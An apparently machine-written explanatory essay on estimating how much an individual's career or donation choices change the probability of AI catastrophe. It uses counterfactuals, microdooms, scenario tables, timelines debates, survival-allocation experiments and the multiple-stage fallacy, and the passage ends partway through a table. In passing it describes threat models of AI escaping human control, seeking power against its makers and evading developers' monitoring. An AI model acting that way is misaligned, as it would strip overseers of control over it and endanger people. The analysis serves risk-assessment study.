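# Estimating the Effect of One's Own Actions on AI Outcomes

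## What one person has to estimate

A person deciding how to act on AI risk has to estimate how much a single choice, such as taking a job or giving money, changes the probability that advanced AI turns out well or badly. This change is usually far smaller than the overall danger, which is what public argument about AI risk is mostly about, and it is harder to estimate. The methods for estimating it come from epidemiology, decision theory and forecasting as much as from AI research.

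The possible outcomes of AI differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promises a world without poverty or disease, according to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*. But AI could also escape human control once it becomes more capable than people, and in the worst case it could kill everyone.

Employees of AI companies, donors and customers all face the question of how much their own actions affect AI outcomes. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow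 automated AI development. Donors can fund political groups. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, Public First, which favors stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million, and its rival Leading the Future, which favors lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Customers can cancel their subscriptions. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports the organizers' claim of more than 2.5 million participants, which includes both people who cancelled a subscription and people who only shared the news.

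Another example is a software engineer at an ordinary company who is thinking of moving into AI safety research, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The engineer has no letter to sign or fortune to give, and can only choose where to work.

### The difference one choice makes

Call the action under consideration A and the person's next-best alternative B. The difference made is

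P(outcome if I do A) − P(outcome if I do B),

the probability of the outcome if the person takes the action, minus its probability if they take the alternative. For a bad outcome such as an AI catastrophe, a negative result is good news, because it means that A makes the catastrophe less likely.

Epidemiologists define the effect of a treatment in much the same way. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives the size of an effect as the outcome for one individual under one treatment minus the outcome for the same individual, at the same time, under another. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a patient who took the pill cannot also have gone without it. Medical researchers get around this by comparing large groups of patients, but advanced AI will arrive only once, so there is no second group to compare. So the person has to rely on judgment for both terms of the subtraction,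 which are probabilities because the person does not know how things would end under either action.

The effect of an action depends heavily on B, the alternative it is compared with. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer in someone who would otherwise not smoke, but it can prevent lung cancer in someone who would otherwise smoke two packs. As *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* points out, the effect of smoking a pack a day is therefore undefined until someone names the comparison. The same is true of the effect of working on AI safety.

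B includes what the engineer and the employer would do if the engineer turned the job down. The engineer might stay put and donate part of a salary, or join a different safety team six months later. The employer would go to the next name on its list or leave the post empty. Comparing the new job with a world in which the engineer vanishes leaves out these possibilities, and this kind of omission can make a harmful action look beneficial. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The injured person comes round, but with permanent spinal damage. Compared with no help at all, the bystander saved a life, but the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery, so the bystander's actual effect was to cause the spinal damage.

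Mistakes about B can also make an action look worse than it is. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has made less difference than 100 lives if someone else would have taken the job. 80,000 Hours used to make this argument to people choosing careers, but partly withdrew it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), because when a candidate turns down a skilled job, there is often no suitable substitute and the role stays empty. An engineer who assumes that an equally good replacement is available may therefore greatly underestimate the difference they would make.

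The alternative also has to be the person's best other realistic option, not merely the default. If the engineer could also go into AI policy, and thinks that would be more useful than staying put, then policy work is B. A mediocre plan will look good if it is compared only with a worse one.

One well-known defense of building dangerous systems depends mainly on the choice of B. By Coxon's account, as Nolan relays it, Anthropic's staff understand the risks but race ahead because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Here A is a careful company building very powerful AI first, and B is a less careful company building it first. On that comparison, carrying on can lower the risk even when the work is extremely risky. Someone who has the same view of the technology but thinks the realistic alternative is a slowdown covering every company will reach a different answer. An employee's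 comparison is also different, because Anthropic would go on building with or without one researcher. Coxon had to compare an Anthropic that employed Coxon with one that did not.

### The overall danger is a different number

The percentages that circulate in the news are background probabilities, which are the probabilities of outcomes before anyone singles out one person's choice. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Elon Musk put the chance of AI destroying humanity at up to 20 percent, and that Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

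These people are not all estimating the same event, since things could go very badly with most of humanity still alive. Even small changes in wording can change the estimates. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5 percent for AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. It was 10 percent when the question specified that the cause was humans losing control of AI, even though the first outcome includes the second and so must be at least as likely. Anyone using one of these figures has to check which outcome it describes.

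A worse mistake is to treat the background probability as the difference one person makes. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley published *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a short post about this confusion. A *Pascal's mugging* is an argument for making a sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and *p(doom)* is slang for the background probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people worry that the case for AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that it can't be, because p(doom) is high.

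Thornley answers with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin that sends everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You find it absurdly unlikely that the stranger can do this. The stranger protests that the offer can't be a mugging, because there is a 50 percent chance of everyone going to hell, which is far from remote. Nobody should hand over a wallet because of this argument.

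Let q be the probability that the stranger can really do it. If you refuse, the probability of hell is 1/2, whatever q is. If you pay, it is 1/2 × (1 − q), because the payment matters only when the stranger is truthful and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. Paying therefore changes the probability of hell by −q/2. If q is one in a trillion, for example, handing over your wallet reduces the probability by half a trillionth.

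The background probability limits how much anyone can reduce the risk, since nobody can take more than ten percentage points off a 10 percent risk. Within that limit, it reveals very little about how much difference one person's actions would make. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but was still working at Anthropic when Coxon left.

One commenter objected that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society should do. That is a fair defense, because if the risk is high, it is reasonable to suppose that a government could reduce it, and few people in the debate would dispute that. The claim that a single person could reduce it needs a separate argument.

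Thornley thinks that such an argument exists, because the situation is still open and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the large decisions. A person's chance of averting catastrophe is therefore far higher than the stranger's chance of fixing the coin. That seems right, but the stranger's chance is a very low bar, and the number of acquaintances between two people is not enough to determine how much one can influence the other. Commenters also objected that the stranger either helps or does nothing, whereas people working on AI safety have some small chance of causing the catastrophe. Many in the field believe that some respected projects are doing harm, though they disagree about which ones. An estimate of the difference a person makes has to include both the chance of helping and the chance of doing harm, and it can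 be negative.

### Expected value and the microdoom

To decide whether a small change in probability is worth a career, a person has to combine it with the size of what is at stake. The standard tool is expected value, the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Write V for how good or bad a result is. Then

expected value of A = P(catastrophe if A) × V(catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe if A) × V(no catastrophe).

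The same formula holds for B. Subtracting one from the other, and assuming that each result is equally good or bad whichever action led to it, leaves

[P(catastrophe if A) − P(catastrophe if B)] × [V(catastrophe) − V(no catastrophe)].

The first bracket is the difference the person makes. The second is the stakes, which are the same for everyone with the same values. Salary, enjoyment and similar considerations are additional.

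The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has an example of what goes wrong when someone forgets the first bracket. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also wasted if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. The student has overlooked that studying changes the probability of passing. The fatalist who holds that AI will go well or badly regardless, and that safety work is pointless either way, makes the same slip. (The fatalist might still be right that the change is tiny, but that would take a separate argument.)

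For changes as small as one person can expect to make, percentages are awkward. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a more convenient unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom comes to

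8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

expected present lives. The post goes on to put a price on this. Saving a life through the best global health charities costs roughly $5,000, so at that rate one microdoom averted is worth $40 million.

The 8,000 lives are an *expected* value, a probability-weighted average over the ways events could unfold. In nearly all of them, the engineer's choice doesn't affect whether catastrophe happens, and in a very few it changes the fate of everyone. The figure also assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A permanent loss of human control would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed fewer people, or perhaps none. Risk analysts have a comparable unit for individuals, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom reduces each person's risk of death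 by one micromort.

A background probability of 10 percent is 100,000 microdooms, so someone who averts one microdoom lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9.9999 percent. No survey or forecast could detect that change. Philosophers disagree about whether to act on very small probabilities at all, but *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks.

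### Seeing an action and taking it

The word "if" in the definition can refer to learning that something is true or to making it true, and the first reading gives wrong answers. For example, someone indoors who sees that passing cars have their windshield wipers on can be nearly certain that it is raining, but a driver who turns on the wipers under a clear sky does not make rain any more likely.

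Watching traffic can't show whether rain causes wipers to move or wipers cause rain. Rain, wet windshields and moving wipers occur together, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that records of all three are equally compatible with wipers causing rain. It helps to intervene, for instance by wetting the windshields with a hose and checking whether rain becomes more likely. In the notation Pearl and Mackenzie use in *The Book of Why*, P(rain | wipers on) is the probability of rain given that one sees the wipers moving, and P(rain | do(wipers on)) is its probability given that someone switches them on. Calculating the difference made requires the second kind of probability for both A and B.

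With AI, it is easier to confuse what an action reveals with what it causes. An outsider who learns that an Anthropic researcher has quit over safety may sensibly become more worried, because the resignation is a sign of what people inside the company know. Coxon had no reason to count that extra worry as damage when deciding whether to leave, because whatever insiders know was already true before the resignation. Coxon did have to weigh effects such as the vacancy at Anthropic and the publicity, which turned out to be large. According to Ghaffary, the posts drew more than 100 million views.

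### The order of the estimate

Once A and B are clear, the engineer can list the ways AI's future might go and judge how much the move changes in each, taking care when multiplying one uncertain probability by another. Someone who distrusts their own figures can use a background probability from forecasters or from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Bets on what will happen *if* somebody acts have the same problem as the wipers. The engineer next has to estimate their share of results that nobody produces alone, such as the progress of a research field, the outcome of an election or the success of a boycott, and then subtract the possible harm. Other people complicate the figure because they may be making the same estimate with the same mistakes, or making the same choice for the same reasons. After accounting for all this, the engineer can ask whether the number is too small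 to act on and how far anyone should trust it.

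## Listing scenarios and estimating the effect in each

Most people could only guess how much taking a new job would change the chance of an AI catastrophe. The question becomes easier if they divide the future into a few kinds of scenario and estimate the effect in each. In some scenarios the effect is close to zero for a clear reason, and the others are specific enough to think about.

### The calculation

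Start with the action A and the next-best alternative B. Next comes a scenario table, a list of mutually exclusive ways the future could go, each with a probability. The probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, so many tables need a row for everything the other rows leave out. For each scenario, the person writes down the causal path from the action to the outcome and estimates how much choosing A over B changes the probability of catastrophe there. Multiplying each change by the probability of its scenario, and adding up the results, gives the difference made:

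difference made = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of scenario 1, and d₁ is the probability of catastrophe in that scenario if the person does A minus the probability if the person does B.

Without a causal path, each d is only a guess. For a safety researcher, the path might begin with a better way to detect deception in AI systems. The company with the most capable system has to hear of the method, believe in it and adopt it in time. The method then has to catch a fault that nobody would otherwise have caught, and the company has to fix the fault rather than release the system anyway. Writing out these steps makes it easier to see the weak points, such as the possibility that an excellent method arrives a year too late to have any effect.

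The formula assumes that the scenarios are equally probable under A and B. That is wrong for someone who campaigns for a treaty, since the whole purpose of the campaign is to make some scenarios likelier than others. In that case each scenario needs two probabilities, and its contribution is

P(scenario if A) × P(catastrophe in it if A) − P(scenario if B) × P(catastrophe in it if B).

Suppose the campaign moves one millionth of the probability from a world where catastrophe is nearly certain to a world where it is nearly impossible. That averts almost one microdoom, even though the campaign doesn't change the chance of catastrophe within either world.

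A simpler solution is to define the scenarios by facts that the person can't influence, such as how hard it is to keep very capable AI under control, and to include everything else in the causal path from the person's action to the outcome. "Worlds where safety research succeeds" would be a poor scenario for the engineer, because the engineer's own work might contribute to that success.

### The engineer's table

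The engineer who is considering a move into AI safety research might draw up the table below. All its numbers are invented.

| Kind of world | Probability | Change in risk if the engineer moves | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: catastrophe is very unlikely whatever anyone does | 50% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Doomed: catastrophe is nearly certain | 20% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Contested: safety work can decide the outcome | 30% | 1/1,000 chance of lowering it by 1 percentage point | 3 microdooms averted |

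In the contested worlds, the engineer's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being useful at the point where it counts, and if it is, it lowers the risk by one percentage point. The sum is

0.30 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000003,

or 3 microdooms averted. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that comes to 24,000 expected present lives.

The engineer did not need to know the background probability. Given the table, it could be from about 20 to about 50 percent, depending on how dangerous the contested worlds are, and the estimate would still be 3 microdooms.

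The 1 in 1,000 figure is the least reliable entry. It has to account for what another candidate would have done in the same job. It also combines the probabilities of several uncertain steps, and people often make mistakes when multiplying such probabilities.

The engineer can find out which entries matter by changing each one tenfold. Dividing any of the three numbers by ten cuts the total to 0.3 microdooms. Raising the chance of being useful to 1 in 100, or the reduction in risk from useful work to ten percentage points, increases the total to 30 microdooms. The 30 percent chance that the world is contested can rise only to 100 percent, which would bring the total to 10 microdooms.

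The odds of the three kinds of world can change a good deal without changing the answer much. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt, the organization's chief scientist, almost doubled the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to just under 30. That is a big revision for a forecast, but doubling a scenario's probability only doubles its contribution to the estimate, whereas the 1 in 1,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. An engineer with a free weekend would therefore do better to ask people at AI companies how often they adopt outside research, and how long they take, than to refine the odds of each world.

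The tenfold test can't show whether an estimate of zero is right, because ten times zero is still zero. The engineer entered "about 0" for 70 percent of all possible worlds. In the contested worlds, the engineer's expected effect is ten in a million. If the move also lowered the risk in safe worlds by six in a million, those worlds would add another 3 microdooms, doubling the total. The engineer should therefore check the zeros separately, by asking whether there is any believable path from the job to the outcome in a world that looks safe or hopeless.

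### Leverage

In the engineer's table, the contested worlds have less than a third of the probability but account for all of the effect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, uses *leverage* to mean the impact a person can expect to have if a scenario comes true. A scenario deserves attention in proportion to its probability times its leverage. A scenario with a 10 percent probability matters as much to a decision as one with a 50 percent probability if the person can do five times as much good in it.

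So the engineer should often choose projects as if the world were contested, while still believing it is probably safe. Homeowners reason the same way when they buy a smoke alarm, which is useful only in the unlikely case that the house catches fire.

People easily confuse high risk with high leverage. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt argued that the safety community had concentrated too much on overly optimistic worlds, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones. That is a good reason to look again at the doomed worlds, because they have more risk to remove, but it doesn't by itself justify working on them. Since the doomed worlds have a 20 percent probability, the engineer would have to find something that lowers the risk in them by more than 15 in a million for them to contribute more than the contested worlds do now.

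### Planning for short or broad timelines

During 2026 people in AI safety argued at length about how leverage relates to *timelines*, the time left until AI transforms the world. In March, Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* against planning for any single date. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80 percent chance that the right date was between 3 and 100 years away. Ord therefore defended slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord saw a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive sooner, so the book would keep 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. That summer Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the median was still 2038, but that AI that powerful could arrive within nine months.

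The 80 percent is a fair estimate of the book's value, but a would-be writer also has to consider B, which might have an immediate effect. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, by Trevor Levin of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, works through a similar choice. A student can take a policy job now or first spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would then make the student's work 40 percent more effective each year through 2036, after which the advantage disappears.

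Levin uses Greenblatt's weights for when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15 percent before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. On these weights, a student would lose 15 points by missing the period before 2029 but gain 40 percent of the 45 points for 2029–2036, which is 18. Getting the degree is therefore better by 3 points.

Levin then adds leverage by supposing that a year's work does three times as much good before 2029 as in the following eight years, and only a third as much after 2036. Rescaled to add up to 100, the weights become 44, 24, 19 and 13. Studying now loses 44 points and gains 17, so the student should take the job.

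Levin admits that the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But the conclusion can survive a large error. With the later multipliers held fixed, the degree loses as soon as early work counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036, because 1.2 × 15 is 18. (Levin is on leave from a master's program and probably won't go back.)

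Greenblatt makes most of the case for expecting early work to count for more. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them matters more. They can also target their work better, because they already know which companies, techniques and political leaders will probably be involved, while someone preparing for 2040 has to guess.

Forethought replies that a longer wait has advantages too. Money and the number of trained researchers can grow, and people will understand the problem better. Forethought also points out that the stakes may differ between scenarios. In a very fast transition, a handful of people might seize control of almost everything even if humans keep control of AI, so preventing an AI takeover would save a worse future. Taylor estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth 29 percent more if AI research became fully automated in 2035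 rather than 2027, and MacAskill's estimate was 54 percent. If they are right, reducing the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. In the scenario formula, this amounts to multiplying each row by its own stakes before adding.

MacAskill and Taylor concede that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Their advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet the higher bar in the 2027 scenario, but donors probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully at short notice. People who want to improve the future that follows, rather than prevent a takeover, should give more weight to scenarios at least ten years away.

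By the end of the year many forecasters expected AI to arrive sooner. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The evidence that moved them most was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI. Later that month, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez told listeners waiting for the right moment to move into AI safety that it had come, because 2027 might be the last year they could make a difference.

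Others thought the forecasts went further than the evidence supported. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than the famous charts suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains evidence for both views. In March, the company's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 46 percent, though humans were still central to the work.

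Both camps could accept the rule Mowshowitz (2026) proposes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if AI takes longer. Mowshowitz put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. The rule is hard for one person to meet, but a research community can meet it by dividing the work, with some people ready for next year and others working on projects that take longer.

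The debate gives the engineer a reason to split the contested row by date. Suppose that retraining takes a year, and that in a third of the contested worlds the important decisions come before the year is up. Those worlds contribute nothing, so the total falls from 3 microdooms to 2. If early worlds also offer triple the leverage to anyone who is ready, the engineer should look hard for a job that needs no retraining, even if it is less impressive.

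### Several catastrophes at once

Preventing an AI catastrophe does less good if a pandemic or a nuclear war then ruins the future anyway. When several risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each:

P(surviving everything) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

If humanity has only a 50 percent chance of surviving the other risks, reducing AI risk by 3 microdooms lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 1.5 microdooms, because in half the cases where the engineer's work prevents an AI catastrophe, another catastrophe happens anyway.

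*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how to direct spending when humanity must survive more than one risk. If humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, a project that raises the 4 percent to 9 percent is better than one that raises the 40 percent to 80 percent. The first project makes the chance of surviving both risks 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent), while the second makes it 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent). The larger gain helps less because humanity would probably succumb to the deadlier risk anyway.

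The general rule also uses what Elga and colleagues call *addressability* (a), the amount by which spending the whole budget on a risk would raise the chance of surviving it. A little extra money spent on one risk raises the chance of overall survival in proportion to a times the chance of surviving all the other risks. The chance of surviving the others equals the current chance of overall survival divided by s, the chance of surviving the risk in question. Since the current chance of overall survival is the same whichever risk is considered, the next dollar should go to the risk with the highest a/s. Spending on a risk lowers its a/s, so the best plan is to spend on the risk with the highest ratio until it equals the next highest, and then divide spending to keep the two equal.

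The following example uses invented and very grim numbers, with a budget of $100 million.

| Risk | Chance of surviving it now (s) | Gain from the whole budget (a) | s/a | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | $75 million |
| Pandemic | 40% | 40 points | 1.0 | $25 million |
| Nuclear war | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | nothing |

With no spending, the chance of surviving all three is 4.8 percent. An even split raises it to about 12.4 percent, putting everything into AI to 14.4 percent, and the best allocation to 15 percent.

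Elga and colleagues tested whether people find such answers by intuition. They asked members of the American public to imagine running an organization that reduces existential risk. Each participant read how likely each of three independent disasters was and how much spending the full budget on it would lower that likelihood. They then divided a hypothetical $100 million among the three risks, aiming to minimize the chance that any of the disasters happened. The researchers wrote 120 problems and gave each person six. The best answers ranged from an even split to putting everything on one risk. In the first experiment, 783 people finished and passed an attention check.

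The participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets all the money and about 1.10 when all three get the same amount. Entropy averaged 0.83 for the best answers and 1.03 for the participants' answers. Some of that gap may be an artifact of averaging. If the researchers calculated entropy from the average answer to each problem, as their wording suggests, then participants who each favored a different risk would look as if they had each split the money.

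The other finding does not have this weakness. Participants gave more to risks that were cheap to reduce, but they put too little weight on how likely humanity was to survive each one. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model with one weight for each consideration, first to the participants' answers and then to the best answers. The participants' weight on addressability was about four-fifths of what it should have been, and their weight on the chance of survival was about a quarter. They also had not added the chances of survival instead of multiplying them, because someone who did that would put the whole budget on the most addressable risk, which the participants did not do.

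A second experiment tested whether better wording would help. One group of 797 people read how much spending would raise the chance of *avoiding* each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, so they could see almost directly where to spend. Neither version helped, as the correlation between participants' answers and the best answers was 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment. The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

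Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers complete plans instead, each labeled with how much it would reduce the overall risk, so that nobody has to compare projects one at a time. They did not test this. The participants were members of the public spending imaginary money, and each extra dollar in the experiment did as much good as the one before, which is rarely true of real spending. Policymakers might do better, but the results give little reason to expect it.

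For an individual, the correction is large only when the risks are large. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving AI and a 99 percent chance of surviving pandemics. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point then reduces the overall risk by 0.99 points, while the same reduction in pandemic risk reduces it by 0.80. That difference is small compared with the engineer's tenfold uncertainties. But for someone who gives humanity only a 5 percent chance of surviving AI, reducing pandemic risk by one point reduces the overall risk by only 0.05 points, and work on almost anything except AI looks nearly futile.

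Real risks are also not independent. AI could help someone design a pandemic, and recklessness that leads to one of these disasters makes the other more likely too. Multiplying the chances of survival within each row of the scenario table, and then adding up the rows, accounts for this. If the contested worlds have a 20 percent chance of some other existential catastrophe, the engineer's 3 microdooms become 2.4, regardless of how safe the remaining worlds are.

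## Errors in multiplying conditional probabilities

The engineer's 1 in 1,000 chance of doing useful work stands for a chain of guesses. Multiplying such guesses is a normal way to estimate something complicated, but small changes in them have a large effect on the result. If ten stages each have an 80 percent chance of happening, the overall chance is 11 percent. At 90 percent each, it is 35 percent, more than three times as high, and few people can tell whether they are 80 or 90 percent sure of something.

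The rule behind the calculation is not in doubt. For three events it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. If all the factors are right, the product is right, however many there are. But people tend to get the later factors wrong, often in the same direction.

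### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this error the multiple-stage fallacy about ten years ago. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's account of its three components. People don't revise their beliefs enough after supposing that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid assigning probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent.

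Giving every stage a middling probability is enough to make almost any event look improbable. Someone who knows little about a stage will often give a modest-sounding 50 percent, but six such answers multiply to 1.6 percent, which is a very confident prediction that the event won't happen. The result is the same for any event divided into six stages that each get 50 percent.

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps in a sequence gives the probability of that sequence, which is lower than the probability of the outcome if other sequences can also lead to it. For example, the chance that a house burns down because somebody left a pan on the stove and the smoke alarm failed is lower than the chance that it burns down for any reason.

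The hardest part of multiplying conditional probabilities is revising each one enough to account for success at the earlier stages. The standard example is a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump would probably fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 50 percent chance of being a brilliant campaigner. Brilliant campaigners have a 95 percent chance of passing each of six stages, and ordinary ones have a 10 percent chance. The chance of passing the first stage is then 52.5 percent, and someone who uses that figure for all six stages gets a 2 percent chance of passing them all. But a candidate who has passed the first stage is probably brilliant, so the chance of passing the second is 87 percent. It rises to 94 percent for the third and about 95 percent for each stage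 after that. Multiplying these revised probabilities gives the correct overall chance of 37 percent.

Engineers can make the same mistake with machines. The nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama, had five emergency cooling systems. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing (another invented figure) and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 10 billion. But their control cables ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

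Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid despite these errors. People who refuse to multiply tend to make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, by judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The mismatched answers about extinction in AI Impacts' survey are an example.

### When any one of several things would be enough

The same arithmetic can make a disaster look almost certain. If ten independent events could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a 20 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is

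1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 percent.

This is 100 percent minus the 11 percent from the ten-stage chain. If each event has a 10 percent chance, the result is 65 percent.

Disjunctive arguments about AI risk usually list ways for things to go wrong, any one of which would be enough. Slightly overestimating the probability of each item produces a large overestimate of the total, and the items are rarely independent. If every item requires an AI that can evade its developers' monitoring, and there is a 20 percent chance of such an AI, the total can't be above 20 percent however long the list is.

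In an example from Harms, humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone with no special knowledge of any particular year puts the chance of surviving each one at 99 percent. Multiplying these chances implies a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone, but that figure comes mostly from the number of years. Pessimists can make the same mistake when they argue that two dozen separate things must all go right. At 95 percent each, humanity's chance is only 29 percent, but a civilization that gets the first twelve right is probably good at handling such problems, so its odds on the rest should be higher.

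### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind in AI safety comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote in April 2021 as an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the chance that six things would all happen by 2070, each given the ones before it:

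1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that do but look attractive anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, with enormous damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
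6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The product was about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised it to about 10 percent, apparently without publishing which stages had changed, according to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in such forecasts. Small changes could have been enough, since raising each of six stages from 61 to 68 percent raises the product from about 5 to about 10 percent.

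Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suspected that Carlsmith's 5 percent came from splitting the argument into stages. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* observes that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every stage will end up near 1.5 percent with six stages and near 12.5 percent with three, and that 5 percent falls between the two. Carlsmith had also restated the argument so that humanity survives if any one premise fails, but Soares thought this didn't help, because moderate guesses then push the chance of survival up to 98 percent. Soares wanted people to consider many routes to disaster, and also to list the conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take it seriously. With Soares's illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60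 percent for these, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need every step. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the conditional probabilities. A good breakdown includes only the steps the argument needs, and a hidden factor that affects several of them, such as a candidate's talent, should be its own premise. An AI catastrophe has at least two or three necessary steps, since someone has to build the AI and people then have to fail to control it. Carlsmith doubted that routes outside the six premises accounted for close to half of the risk. He also pointed out that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, so not all the conditions in Soares's chain are necessary.

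Format seems to have had less to do with the disagreement than Soares feared. A shorter version of Carlsmith's argument, with three premises, also came to about 5 percent, though Carlsmith may have adjusted one estimate to match the other. If Carlsmith had guessed 50 percent for every premise, the shorter version would have come out eight times as high as the longer one. Soares's estimates were 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six, a difference of 8 points. Soares and Carlsmith were still 64 points apart when both used six premises.

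The objection about updating is harder to answer. If the early premises come true, the people who predicted the whole sequence deserve more trust about the later stages. Carlsmith agreed, but noted that how hard AI is to control has no obvious connection to when it arrives.

### Two estimates just under 3 percent

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a chain of five stages in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each stage is a way humanity could escape, and its probability is conditional on the earlier escapes having failed.

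| Escape | Chance that it works |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
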